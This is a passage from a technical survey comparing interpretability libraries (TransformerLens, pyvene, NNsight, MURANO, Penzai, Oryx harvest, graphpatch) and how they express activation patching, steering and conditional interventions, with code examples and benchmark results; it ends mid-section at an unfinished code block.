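The rewritten models were also not exact copies, because by default the library changed the weights on loading. It folded the learned scaling factors of the normalisation steps into the matrices that follow them, and it centred the matrices that write to the residual stream. These steps simplify some analyses and are meant to preserve the model's predictions, but they change the activations, so a probe or steering vector from the original model may not work on the processed one. Rounding causes further differences. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, where a router sends each token to a few of several MLP blocks. In half precision, the standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002. Routing amplifies small errors because a tiny difference can make the router choose another block.

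Version 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, wraps the HuggingFace implementation. The new `TransformerBridge` class uses an adapter for each architecture to identify which original modules are the embedding, attention blocks, MLP blocks and so on, and attaches uniformly named hook points to them. At its release, the bridge covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. It leaves the original weights unchanged by default, but researchers who need the old processing can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. `HookedTransformer` still works in version 3, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

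Wrapping a model takes less work than rewriting it, but it gives the library less control. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the bridge can stop a forward pass at a chosen layer by raising an exception, but it cannot start one in the middle, because the loop over the layers is in HuggingFace's code. A patching sweep therefore has to recompute the early layers for each run, even if only layer 20 changes. The bridge also still reimplements some of the computation. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, for models such as GPT-2, which compute queries, keys and values with one matrix, the bridge splits the combined array and computes the attention weights from the scores itself.

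The bridge's `generate` method meets both conditions of task 3 because it pads batches on the left and uses the key-value cache unless the user turns it off. It can also return activations for the generated text, but it computes them in one extra forward pass over the finished text. A hook like `steer_first` would change at most one position in that pass, so the returned activations differ from those that produced the text.

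### The objection to shared state

Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, objects that TransformerLens requires users to "manage global state of hooks". Penzai, Johnson's library for JAX, avoids hooks by inserting new layers into a copy of the model. A hook, by contrast, changes the model object itself, so every function that later uses the object gets the modified behaviour, even if the function's own code doesn't mention the hook. PyTorch's developers similarly warn that *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which applies a hook to all modules, adds global state and is only for debugging and profiling.

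The usual reply is to let the program remove the hooks automatically. In the example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, `hook.remove()` comes after the forward pass, so it never runs if the pass fails. A context manager, which is Python's construct for code with guaranteed cleanup, closes this gap in a few lines:

```python
@contextmanager
def hooked(*pairs):
    handles = []
    try:
        for module, f in pairs:
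            handles.append(module.register_forward_hook(f))
        yield
    finally:
        for handle in handles: handle.remove()
```

The hooks are active inside a block that starts with `with hooked((layer, ablate), (layer, steer)):`. When the block ends, even with an error, Python runs the `finally` clause, which removes the hooks. TransformerLens provides the same feature through `model.hooks(...)`, and its `run_with_hooks` also removes the hooks by default.

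This largely answers the objection for leftover hooks, provided people use the context manager. TransformerLens also has `add_hook`, which leaves cleanup to the user, and permanent hooks, which the normal reset doesn't remove.

Even with automatic removal, hooks affect every run of the model while the block is open. Suppose a researcher opens a block that steers the model and, inside it, calls a helper function that runs the source prompt for activation patching. The helper uses the same model object, so it saves a steered activation. In the earlier numerical example, this mistake changed the intended $(3, 6)$ to $(5, 6)$. The same problem arises when two threads share a model. To prevent it, interventions must belong to a run instead of to the model.

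Johnson's point about JAX also holds. JAX's transformations are designed for functions whose results depend only on their arguments, and a list of hooks stored on a model is an additional, hidden input. The answer that uses context managers applies only to eager PyTorch.

The current TransformerLens bridge generates with a cache and can split a model across GPUs. The same paper's further criticisms that TransformerLens lacked efficient sampling and could not spread a model over several devices are therefore out of date.

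### TDHook

TDHook (Poupart, 2025) is a library whose main interface removes hooks automatically. It works with any PyTorch model and stores activations, gradients and other results in TensorDicts, which are dictionaries of arrays that programs can handle as a single object. It also includes more than 25 ready-made methods, including probing, activation patching and steering.

TDHook's get-set interface separates describing an experiment from running it. The user wraps the model and opens a run context with the inputs. Within the context, a "get" call requests the activation at a module and a "set" call specifies a replacement. Each call registers the necessary hook, and a "get" returns a proxy, an object that stands in for a value that does not exist yet. When the context ends, the library runs the model, the hooks fill in the requested values, and the library removes the hooks. The user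 can then retrieve the values from the proxies. Poupart modelled this interface on Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' library NNsight, but TDHook uses ordinary PyTorch hooks underneath.

Poupart compared TDHook with four other libraries. From the documentation of each, he took the introductory task and rebuilt it in TDHook:

| Library | Task |
|---|---|
| Captum | Integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output |
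| Zennit | Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes such contributions backwards through the layers |
| NNsight | A causal intervention |
| TransformerLens | Saving activations |

The benchmark covered more than a hundred variations of model size, batch size, random seed and other parameters. It measured time, main memory and GPU memory, with setup counted separately from the run. The machine had a 40 GB share of an Nvidia A100 GPU, seven processor cores and 100 GB of main memory.

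TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at computing integrated gradients for several targets, with and without the GPU. Captum used little memory but became slow with large batches. TransformerLens needed extra memory during setup to convert the model to its own format, and larger models needed more. TDHook took up about half as much disk space as TransformerLens because it requires only PyTorch and TensorDict.

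The twofold speed-up is weak evidence about hooks as a design. Poupart attributes Captum's slowness to computing gradients for one scalar output at a time. The results for TransformerLens concern the old rewritten models, because the bridge came out the following year, and TDHook did not reproduce that task exactly. The benchmark also didn't test combined interventions. Its most useful finding for choosing an abstraction is the overhead of converting a model, which supports wrapping models instead of rewriting them.

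### Hooks as aspect-oriented programming

Software engineers met a similar problem long before interpretability research. Some code, such as logging or access checks, has to run at many places in a program, and writing it into each place clutters the program. In 1997 Gregor Kiczales and colleagues proposed aspect-oriented programming, which keeps such code in separate units and inserts it automatically. AspectJ, an extension of Java, is the best-known implementation. Its main concepts correspond closely to hooks:

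| Concept | Meaning | Equivalent with hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Join point | A moment in the run at which extra code can act | The call of a module or hook point |
| Pointcut | An expression that selects join points | A name, or a filter over names |
| Advice | The code that runs there | The hook function |

In TransformerLens, for example, `add_hook` accepts a function that takes a name and returns true or false, and attaches the hook wherever the function returns true. A filter for names that end in `hook_out` can cover every layer in a single line, as a pointcut would.

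AspectJ is more expressive than PyTorch hooks in two ways that matter for interventions. Its "around" advice runs in place of the original code and can execute that code once, several times or not at all. A forward hook can only replace an output that the module has already computed, so ablating an MLP block with a hook saves no time. AspectJ also lets programmers declare which of two aspects takes precedence. PyTorch orders hooks only by registration and the `prepend` option, so programmers cannot declare that ablations always run before steering.

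Aspect-oriented programming has a well-known weakness called the fragile pointcut problem. If a pointcut selects methods by name and another programmer renames some methods, the pointcut can match too few or too many of them while the program still runs.

Code that attaches hooks by module name may not work on another model, because the names differ. Dumas points out in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* that GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and LLaMA under `model.layers`. PyTorch raises an error when code requests an exact path that does not exist. But if the code uses a simple loop to attach hooks to every module whose name matches a filter, and no name matches, it attaches no hooks and raises no error. The result then looks like an intervention that had no effect.

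Uniform names like those in TransformerLens reduce the problem, but the library's own names change too. Version 3 renamed `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old name still works as an alias, but Larson lists removing the aliases as a candidate change for version 4.

A hook name can also stay the same while the array it refers to changes. The two names above normally refer to the same array, but TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* describes an exception, a type of layer that carries several residual streams in a stack. In this layer, `hook_in` and `hook_out` give access to the whole stack, with an extra axis at the front, while `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` refer only to the active stream. If a researcher attaches `steer_first` to `hook_out` in such a model, `h[0, -1]` selects the first stream of the last prompt. In task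 3, that prompt should remain unsteered, but the code changes it at every position without raising an error. Checking the array's shape would catch this mistake. Checking that a filter matches the expected number of sites would not, though it would catch a renamed module.

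## Interventions written as data

No program can reliably tell in advance which values a PyTorch hook will change. A colleague has to read the code to learn what an experiment does. To repeat the experiment, they have to run that code on a machine that holds the model. Several libraries therefore let researchers write an intervention as data, meaning an object that specifies the sites, operations and values. A separate program, the runtime, carries out the intervention later. Software can check the object before the model runs, save it to a file or send it to another computer.

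### Configurations in pyvene

The simplest object of this kind is a table of settings. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe a PyTorch library of the same name that expresses each intervention as a dictionary. Activation patching at layer 8 looks like this:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
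patched = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
encode = lambda text: tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")
original, changed = patched(
    base=encode("The capital of Spain is"),
    sources=[encode("The capital of Italy is")],
    unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
```

The fields `layer` and `component` identify the site. A component can be a standard name such as `mlp_output`, which pyvene translates into the right module for each supported architecture, or a direct path such as `h[0].mlp.output`. The type `VanillaIntervention` replaces the activation in the base run with the one from the source run. Other types add a vector, add noise, write zeros or only collect the activation for a probe. The `unit` field sets the axis along which the user selects values, which is normally the token position but can also be an attention head or a time step.

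The configuration does not contain the prompts or the position, which are arguments of the call. Because pyvene counts from zero, position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain", but Wu and colleagues call it the third in a comment in one of their examples. A program can check that 3 is a whole number within range, but not that the researcher meant "Spain".

Internally, pyvene uses some PyTorch hooks to save activations and others to overwrite them. A recurrent network runs the same module once per time step, and an ordinary hook would fire every time. Pyvene adds a counter to each hook so that it acts only at the selected step.

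### Static and trainable interventions

A static intervention applies a fixed operation, such as adding a given vector. A trainable one contains parameters that gradient descent adjusts. Wu and colleagues' main example is distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that carries a particular piece of information. In its one-dimensional form, with a learned unit direction $d$, a base activation $h$ and a source activation $\tilde{h}$, it computes

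$$h \mapsto h - (d \cdot h)\,d + (d \cdot \tilde{h})\,d.$$

This operation sets the component along $d$, as in the section on composition, but takes the value from another run. With the Spain and Italy prompts, training adjusts $d$, but not the model's weights, until swapping this one component makes the model answer "Rome".

Wu and colleagues compared this method with a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. They put 47 typically male and 10 typically female names into prompts of the form "Sarah walked because", which the model completes with "she" or "he". They trained one probe and one intervention at every layer and position. The probes classified gender perfectly at almost every site, while the interventions worked at far fewer. The experiment covers only one model and one sentence template, but it clearly shows that a probe can find information at sites where changing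 it has little effect on the output.

### Several runs in one configuration

A configuration can list several interventions, and the field `mode` determines how activations pass between runs. In parallel mode, pyvene inserts activations from several source runs into the same base run. In serial mode, it inserts an activation from the first source run into the second, then inserts an activation from the changed second run into the base run. Serial mode thus expresses the recursive interchange interventions described earlier.

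Wu and colleagues tried both modes with the base prompt "The capital of Spain is" and the source prompts "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is", hoping to make the model answer a question about the language of Italy. In the GPT-2 output printed in *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), "Italian" is the fourth most likely next token in both modes, with probabilities of 3.4% and 3.6%. Neither document gives the probability without the intervention, so it is unclear how much of the probability comes from the patching.

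The mode does not determine the order of two writes at one site. Wu and colleagues write that parallel interventions act "at the same time", which could mean that each function reads the original activation or that they run one after another. The two interpretations give different results for an ablation and a steering vector at layer 12.

For larger experiments, researchers generate the configuration with ordinary Python. Wu's path-patching example uses a loop to list the sender and all the components to keep frozen, and gives each entry a `group_key` so that members of a group take their values from the same source run. Wu and colleagues also reproduced a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues that located where GPT2-XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The code adds noise to the tokens that name the landmark, then restores clean activations to see which ones make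 the model answer "Seattle" again. About 20 lines of code build and run 1,008 configurations, one for each combination of three component types, 48 layers and 7 positions.

The `save` method writes the configuration and any trained parameters to disk and can upload them to HuggingFace. Another researcher can load them onto a copy of the model, but still needs the prompts. pyvene accepts any Python function as an intervention, but according to Wu it can save and load only the built-in types it supports, a restriction that matters for task 2. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex schemes makes pyvene less computationally efficient.

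### The intervention graph

In pyvene, an operation outside the built-in types requires a new function or class. The original version of NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, records individual tensor operations instead. Their experiment that turns "truth" into "lie", which took six lines with a hook, takes three:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
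    out = lm.output.save()
```

The model does not run while Python executes the indented lines. Each line adds to an intervention graph:

1. `mlp.input` returns a proxy for the future activation and adds a node for it to the graph.
2. Every operation on a proxy adds another node, which points to the nodes whose values it needs, and returns a new proxy.
3. When the block ends, NNsight attaches ordinary PyTorch hooks to the modules that the block mentioned and starts the forward pass.
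4. When a hook fires, the runtime executes the part of the graph that begins at that module.
5. The runtime deletes each value once no remaining node needs it, unless the user called `.save()`, and removes the hooks after the run.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the design formally. The model is a graph $C = (V, A, E)$ with variable nodes $V$ for values, apply nodes $A$ for operations and edges $E$ between them. An intervention is a second graph $C' = (V', A', E')$, and two sets of edges connect it to the model:

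$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \quad \text{(getters)}, \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A \quad \text{(setters)}.$$

Steering at layer 12 uses a getter to pass that layer's output to an addition in the intervention graph, and a setter to pass the sum to layer 13. Joining the intervention graph to the model's computation graph in this way is called interleaving.

The combined graph must not contain a loop, which would arise if a program wrote to layer 12 a value computed from layer 20. For every getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, the paper therefore requires that no path leads from the changed operation $a_l$ back to the value $v_i$, and that none connects $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. This condition is stricter than necessary and makes sense only within a single edit. Applied to a whole experiment, it would rule out even the three-line program above, which changes layer 16 and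 then reads the model's output.

The graph can also include gradients, which attribution patching needs. Accessing `.grad` on a proxy adds a node that receives the gradient during the backward pass. For experiments with several forward passes, a session collects traces and runs them in order, so a later trace can use a value from an earlier one.

### Running the graph on a shared server

NNsight can write the graph as JSON and send it to a remote server. If the user passes `remote=True` to `trace`, the graph goes to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded. The user's computer needs only a "meta" version of the model, which contains the shapes of the weights but not their values. NDIF runs the graph where the model is loaded and returns only the saved values. If the model is split across several GPUs, the server assembles the full activation,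 runs the intervention on it and splits it again, so the researcher's code doesn't have to handle the split.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue for the service with a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Better open models existed, but many researchers lacked the hardware or engineering support to run them.

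Garçon, an earlier internal system at Anthropic, also gave researchers remote access to model internals, but it executed arbitrary code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. An intervention graph contains only operations from a known list, which makes it safer for several users to share one copy.

The paper's benchmarks timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, repeating each measurement 128 times. Patching Llama-3.1-8B locally on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with each of NNsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit, a small hook library. Recording a graph first therefore added no noticeable delay. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the other libraries to load models, because it converted the weights, and nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL.

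A second benchmark compared NDIF with local execution on the OPT family of models. All times are in seconds:

| Model | Setup, local | Setup, NDIF | Patching, local | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

Excluding loading time, patching was slower on NDIF at every model size. NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded, so its advantage depends on how often the researcher would otherwise have to load it. With the figures for OPT-66B, loading the model once and keeping it in memory takes less total time than using NDIF if the researcher does at least 28 patching runs. Most users don't have four H100s, so this comparison doesn't apply to them.

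Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send the activation to the user's machine and back.

In a load test, between 1 and 100 simulated users each requested the output of a random layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. NDIF queued the requests and ran a separate forward pass for each, so users shared the memory that holds the weights but not the computation. The authors planned to batch requests later. NNsight has changed since these tests. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, runs the user's Python code on real tensors alongside the forward pass.

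### Typed steps in MURANO

An intervention graph describes what happens inside forward passes. A whole study also involves loading prompts, choosing components, scoring outputs and feeding one result into the next analysis. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes such studies as pipelines of steps, and its framework uses NNsight to access the model.

Each step reads named items from a shared container called `Results` and writes new ones to it. A step declares the names of the items it needs and produces, and can also declare their types. For example, `LoadPrompts` writes a `PromptBatch` under the name `prompts`. `LogitLens` then reads that batch, translates each layer's residual stream into token predictions, and writes a `LogitLensResult`.

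MURANO gives model components standard addresses, called nodes. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query vector of head 3 in layer 5 at the last position. The `SelectComponents` step stores its choices as a list of nodes, which `Ablate` and `Patch` can take as targets and `PathPatch` can take as senders. A researcher can thus rank attention heads in one step and ablate the top-ranked ones in the next without copying layer and head numbers by hand. Manual copying can easily introduce mistakes that are hard to notice.

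Operations handle addresses differently. Only `PathPatch` accepts the query, key or value part of an address. `Record` and `Intervene` take the layer and module as separate arguments instead of an address. Positions also depend on padding, so in one experiment Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated the position of each prompt's last non-padding token from the attention mask.

Before a run, `Pipeline.validate()` checks that earlier steps produce every item a later step needs and that the declared types match. It assumes that the container starts empty. During a run, MURANO checks each step's inputs just before the step starts, but it does not check whether the step's output has the declared type. If a step writes the wrong kind of object, an error occurs only when a later step tries to read it, and only if that step declares an input type.

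Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the framework by repeating two published studies. One, by Wang and colleagues, identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John at the store. A path-patching sweep over all heads again ranked the three reported "name mover" heads as the strongest contributors, and the two reported "negative mover" heads as the strongest in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues also reported that earlier heads influence the name movers' queries, but the repeat found this effect for only two of the three. Ablating all three name movers changed the logit difference only from 3.484 to 3.520. The backup heads described earlier could explain this, but the experiment did not test for them.

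The other reproduction concerned a direction in LLaMA-2-13B that separates true from false statements. Adding it to activations for false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original study by Marks and Tegmark. Subtracting it from activations for true statements gave 98%, compared with 97%. Probe accuracies differed more, by up to 10.5 percentage points.

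These results show that the pipelines can express real studies and recover most of their findings. There is less evidence that they make research easier. The core of the sweep over attention heads took 17 statements in MURANO and 35 in NNsight, and the truth experiment took 10 and 14. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who wrote both versions, note that such counts do not measure usability. They did not measure how long users take or how many errors users make.

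### Task 2: a branch that depends on an activation

In task 2, the program adds a vector $r$ at layers 15 to 23 only if the activation at layer 12 is similar to a stored vector $c$. An ordinary `if` cannot work inside a trace, because Python has to choose a branch before the model has run, when `similarity > 0.5` is still a proxy without a value. JAX raises an error in this case, as described earlier. Recording only one branch is more dangerous. nnScaler's *PyTorch control flow* documents this behavior in another PyTorch tool, where the graph contains the branch that Python took during tracing and every later run follows it.

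The intervention graph can still express the task if the programmer replaces the branch with arithmetic:

```python
with lm.trace(prompts):
    h = lm.model.layers[12].output[0]
    on = (torch.cosine_similarity(h, c, dim=-1) > 0.5)[..., None]
    for i in range(15, 24):
        out = lm.model.layers[i].output[0]
        out[:] = out + on * r
    logits = lm.output.save()
```

The array `on` holds a separate decision for each prompt and position, and the runtime recomputes it each time it executes the graph. If another edit changes layer 12, the user can put that edit before or after the line that computes `on`. The design passes the task. The `for` loop works because its range does not depend on an activation, so Python can run it during tracing and record nine separate writes.

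Arithmetic can replace a branch only if the program can compute both sides every time, so it cannot save time by skipping a slow operation. It also cannot repeat an operation until some condition holds. Multiplying by zero does not remove a value that has overflowed to infinity, because zero times infinity is NaN (not a number) in floating-point arithmetic. `torch.where`, which selects between two arrays, avoids this problem in the forward pass.

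pyvene's documented fields include no condition on an activation at another site. A user can supply two Python functions that share a variable, as in the version with hooks, but pyvene then can't save the configuration. MURANO also has an escape into Python. Its interventions are functions that receive an activation and its node, so one function can store the decision at layer 12 and use it at the later layers. The pipeline remains an inspectable list of steps, but `validate()` cannot check the decision hidden inside the function. Splitting the task into a `Record` step and a later `Intervene` step would not meet the requirement, because the decision would then come from a different forward pass.

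Alternatively, a format can include conditions. The interpretability company Goodfire documents a call that begins `variant.set_when(whale_feature > 0.75, ...)` and makes a model talk like a pirate when the text is about whales. Python evaluates the comparison to a description of the condition rather than to true or false, and the server applies that condition during inference. Blum and colleagues also include conditional writes in their declarative language for serving systems.

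Conditions soon need more than one comparison. For example, *paper programming refusal with conditional activation*, a post about the method behind task 2, includes a rule to refuse if the input is about hate speech or adult content, and another to refuse if it is not about legal advice. The format then needs "or" and "not". Someone will then want to count how many tokens met the condition, or to stop steering after the first refusal. Each addition makes the format more like a programming language, and its designers have to define, implement and document features that Python already has.

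### Finding errors before and during the run

Because the graph exists before the run, NNsight can test it on fake tensors, which have shapes but no values, like the stand-ins JAX uses for tracing. This catches a steering vector of the wrong length before the model starts, which is especially useful if the real run must wait in a queue on a remote server. The test cannot catch a wrong position or two writes in the wrong order, because the shapes are correct either way.

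Errors that depend on values are harder to find here than in eager code. If an activation overflows at layer 15, the error occurs when a hook executes the corresponding node, after Python has left the line that created it. A breakpoint on that line stops the program during tracing, when the variable holds only a proxy. A print statement there would also show only the proxy, so NNsight provides a `log` operation that adds the printing to the graph. To inspect a value that the program neither logged nor saved, the researcher has to add a line that does so and rerun the experiment.

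## Functional transformations of the model

A functional transformation takes a model and returns a modified copy, leaving the original unchanged. For example, after `steered = add_steering(model, v)`, the intervention runs when the researcher calls `steered` but not when they call `model`.

This rules out most of the leaks that hooks allow. Nothing has to be removed after a run, even one that ended with an error. A helper function that runs the source prompt on `model` saves clean activations even if its caller is experimenting with `steered`, whereas with hooks the same helper saved steered ones. Someone can still pass `steered` to the helper by mistake, but the mistake is visible in the call. Reusing the name `model` brings the problem back, because a notebook cell containing `model = add_steering(model, v)` applies the steering twice if the researcher runs it twice.

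### Penzai's tree of layers

The JAX library Penzai applies this idea to the model's structure. A Penzai model is a tree of immutable Python objects. Some are combinators, which are layers that run other layers and pass values between them. `Sequential` runs its children in order, `Residual` adds its child's output to its input, and `Attention` routes queries, keys and values. The rest are simple operations such as `Linear` and `Softmax`.

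Penzai's layers also contain no option flags or run-time branches. To use a key-value cache, for example, the user replaces each `Attention` object with a `KVCachingAttention` object. Johnson designed the library this way so that the printed tree matches the forward pass one to one. An inserted intervention appears in the printout like any other layer.

Researchers edit the tree with selectors, which pick out parts by type, position or a condition. This code ablates a unit direction `d` after layer 12 of a 32-layer model:

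```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Ablate(pz.nn.Layer):
    d: pz.nx.NamedArray
    def __call__(self, h, **side_inputs):
        dot = pz.nx.nmap(jnp.dot)
        along = dot(h.untag("embedding"), self.d.untag("embedding"))
        return h - along * self.d

ablated = (pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(TransformerBlock)
    .assert_count_is(32)
    .pick_nth_selected(12)
    .insert_after(Ablate(d)))
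```

Penzai's arrays have named axes. `untag` turns the "embedding" axis into an ordinary one, and `nmap` applies the dot product separately along all the others. The layer therefore works unchanged if the array has an extra axis, whereas the hook `steer_first` selected the wrong prompt in that case.

The selector finds all transformer blocks, then keeps number 12, counting from zero. Penzai's *Selectors and Selections* (2024) documents `assert_count_is`, which raises an error if the number of matches is wrong. A hook filter doesn't do this check by itself.

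For task 1, the researcher inserts a short sequence instead of a single layer:

```python
pz.nn.Sequential([Ablate(d), SaveIntermediate(), Add(2 * d)])
```

`Add` is another small custom layer, and `SaveIntermediate` comes with Penzai. With the usual numbers, the saved activation is $(0, 4)$, so the probe reads 0, and the next block receives $(2, 4)$. The layers run in list order, so moving `SaveIntermediate` within the list moves the probe. Two separate insertions are riskier because `insert_after` places each new layer directly after the block. If the code inserts the ablation and then the steering, the steering runs first. The printed tree would show this order.

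Selectors also reach values that hooks often can't. In Johnson's example, selecting every `Softmax` inside an `Attention` and inserting a layer after it gives access to the attention weights.

A copy needs little extra memory because it refers to the same `Parameter` objects as the original. The main drawback is that someone has to rebuild each architecture out of Penzai's parts before it can be used. Older versions of TransformerLens also required a rewrite for each architecture. Penzai can already load Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, among others. Johnson supports the design with a worked example, a search for the heads that copy repeated text in Gemma 7B, rather than measurements of speed or users' mistakes.

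### Data effects and their replacement

An inserted layer also needs a way to get a saved activation out of the model. Appending it to a global Python list fails under `jax.jit`, because the list ends up containing stand-ins instead of numbers. Penzai's first version solved this with a system called data effects, which Penzai's *Data Effects* (2024) explains. It collects activations in four steps:

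1. The researcher inserts layers that contain a request, a placeholder for the ability to output a value.
2. The researcher wraps the model in a handler, which replaces each request with a reference carrying the handler's own ID.
3. When the wrapped model runs, the handler creates an empty list and temporarily replaces the references with objects that can append to it.
4. The handler returns the model's output together with the contents of the list.

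The code for this is short:

```python
collector = pz.de.CollectingSideOutputs.handling(
    pz.select(model).at_instances_of(TransformerBlock)
    .insert_after(pz.de.TellIntermediate()))
output, activations = collector(inputs)
```

The list exists only during the call, so JAX can treat the wrapped model as a function without side effects. Other handlers supply random numbers, extra inputs such as attention masks, and state that lasts from one run to the next. A model with state has the form

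$$(y, s') = F(x, s),$$

where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. This is the same form as a decode step with its key-value cache. A run can only use state that the caller passes to it, so a decision left over from an earlier prompt cannot affect it by accident.

Penzai's developers deprecated data effects in version 0.2.0. According to Penzai's *Changes in the V2 API*, even a model that used the same weights in two layers needed a handler, and users had to detach and reattach handlers when they edited such a model. They also couldn't compile a block on its own with `jax.jit` if a handler outside the block managed its effects.

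The current version stores state in mutable objects called variables. This is simpler, but it weakens the protection against leaks. In Penzai's example for saving activations, a layer appends each activation to a list held in a `StateVariable`. If the researcher runs the model on a second prompt without resetting the variable, the first entry in the list still comes from the first prompt. The layers are immutable, but a modified copy shares its variables with the original. The researcher can restore the old guarantee by calling `pz.unbind_variables` to separate the variables from the model, and then passing their values in and out explicitly.

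### JAX's traced programs

Penzai can edit a forward pass because its models expose their steps as objects. For ordinary Python functions, JAX obtains the steps by tracing. It records the operations in a small language called jaxpr. For a function that returns $(x + 1)^2$, written as a product, the recorded program looks roughly like this:

```text
{ lambda ; a:f32[]. let
    b:f32[] = add a 1.0
    c:f32[] = mul b b
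  in (c,) }
```

Each line applies one operation and names the result. The type `f32[]` stands for a single 32-bit number. Ebresafe, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe jaxpr as a first-order language, which means programs cannot pass functions as values. Only a fixed set of operations for calls, branches and loops can contain smaller programs.

A transformation goes through the program line by line and applies its own rule to each line. `jax.grad` applies the chain rule, and `jax.vmap` replaces each operation with a version for a whole batch. An intervention can work the same way. For the input 1, an ordinary run computes $b = 2$ and $c = 4$. If the transformation stores 5 in `b` instead, the next line computes $c = 25$.

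### Collecting and replacing tagged values

Harvest, a part of the experimental JAX library Oryx, provides this transformation. The programmer marks a value with `sow`, which returns it unchanged, much as a `HookPoint` does in TransformerLens. This example follows TensorFlow's *A Tour of Oryx*:

```python
def f(x):
    y = sow(x + 1., name="y", tag="intermediate")
    return y ** 2

reap(f, tag="intermediate")(1.)              # {'y': 2.0}
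plant(f, tag="intermediate")(dict(y=5.), 1.) # 25.0
```

`reap` returns a new function that collects the marked values, and `plant` returns one that takes a dictionary of replacements as an additional argument. Neither changes `f`. Activation patching takes two lines:

```python
saved = reap(model, tag="act", allowlist=["layer_12"])(source)
logits = plant(model, tag="act")(saved, base)
```

The programmer can choose what happens if two values have the same name. In strict mode this is an error, in clobber mode the later value replaces the earlier one, and in append mode harvest collects both in a list. Strict mode catches mistakes such as marking every layer as "layer_12".

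`plant` performs only hard interventions, because the replacement can't depend on the value it replaces. To steer, a researcher has to reap the activation, add the vector and plant the sum in a second run. With two sites, this gives the wrong answer if both activations come from the same clean run. Suppose the researcher wants to add $(2, 0)$ before and after the layer from the earlier example, which adds the first number of the activation to the second. Starting from $(3, 4)$, the first addition should give $(5, 4)$, the layer $(5, 9)$ and the second addition $(7, 9)$. But the clean run gives $(3, 7)$ after the layer, so the researcher plants $(5, 7)$ there, which overwrites the effect of the first addition. To avoid this, they have to reap the second activation again after planting the first. Harvest also has trouble with control flow, and Ebresafe and colleagues found a case in which it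 silently gave wrong results inside a conditional.

Flax, a neural network library for JAX, has its own `sow` for saving values and can also capture the outputs of all modules at once. A code change to Linen, Flax's older interface, made it possible for a function that intercepts method calls to replace sown values. Gradients need a separate mechanism because, according to Flax's *Extracting intermediate values*, JAX has no stable way to store information from the backward pass in objects from the forward pass. The `perturb` method instead adds a variable $\varepsilon$ with the value zero to an activation $h$. The gradient with respect to $\varepsilon$ equals the gradient with respect to $h$, which attribution patching requires.

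### Operation graphs in graphpatch

Harvest only reaches values that the model's author has marked. The PyTorch library graphpatch avoids this by using `torch.compile` to turn each module into a graph of tensor operations, every one of which the researcher can patch:

```python
pg = PatchableGraph(gpt2, **inputs, use_cache=False)
probe = ProbePatch()
with pg.patch({"transformer.h_12.add": [probe, AddPatch(value=v)]}):
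    logits = pg(**inputs)
```

Each node's name gives its path in the module tree followed by its operation, so `transformer.h_12.add` is an addition inside layer 12. In GPT-2, the first addition in a layer produces the residual stream between the attention and MLP blocks, a value that a single hook couldn't replace. Patching the node changes the value for every later operation that uses it, including the second addition. Patches run in list order, so this probe records the stream before the steering.

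The graph also distinguishes repeated calls of one module. If a model calls `linear` twice, graphpatch's *Notes on compilation* shows separate nodes under `linear_0` and `linear_1`, whereas an ordinary hook would fire on both calls. Patches also work with PyTorch's gradients, so a researcher can train the vector in an `AddPatch` with an optimiser.

If graphpatch can't compile a module, by default it silently wraps the module as a whole, so users can patch only its inputs, outputs, weights and stored arrays. Setting the option `error_on_compilation_failure` raises an error instead. Even in a compiled module, a fused attention kernel is a single operation, so the attention weights inside it can't be accessed. If a new version of the model's code adds a multiplication, `mul_3` may also refer to a different multiplication than before, which is another instance of the fragile pointcut problem.

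graphpatch transforms the model only once, when it builds the graph. The patches are temporary state on `pg`, so a helper that calls `pg` inside the `with` block gets patched activations, just as it would with hooks.

### One patch per layer in a single call

Once an intervention is part of an ordinary JAX function, the researcher can apply JAX's other transformations to it. Suppose `saved` holds the MLP outputs from a source prompt of the same length as the base prompt, and the question is which layer's output matters most. The function below is the simplified forward pass with one switch per layer:

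```python
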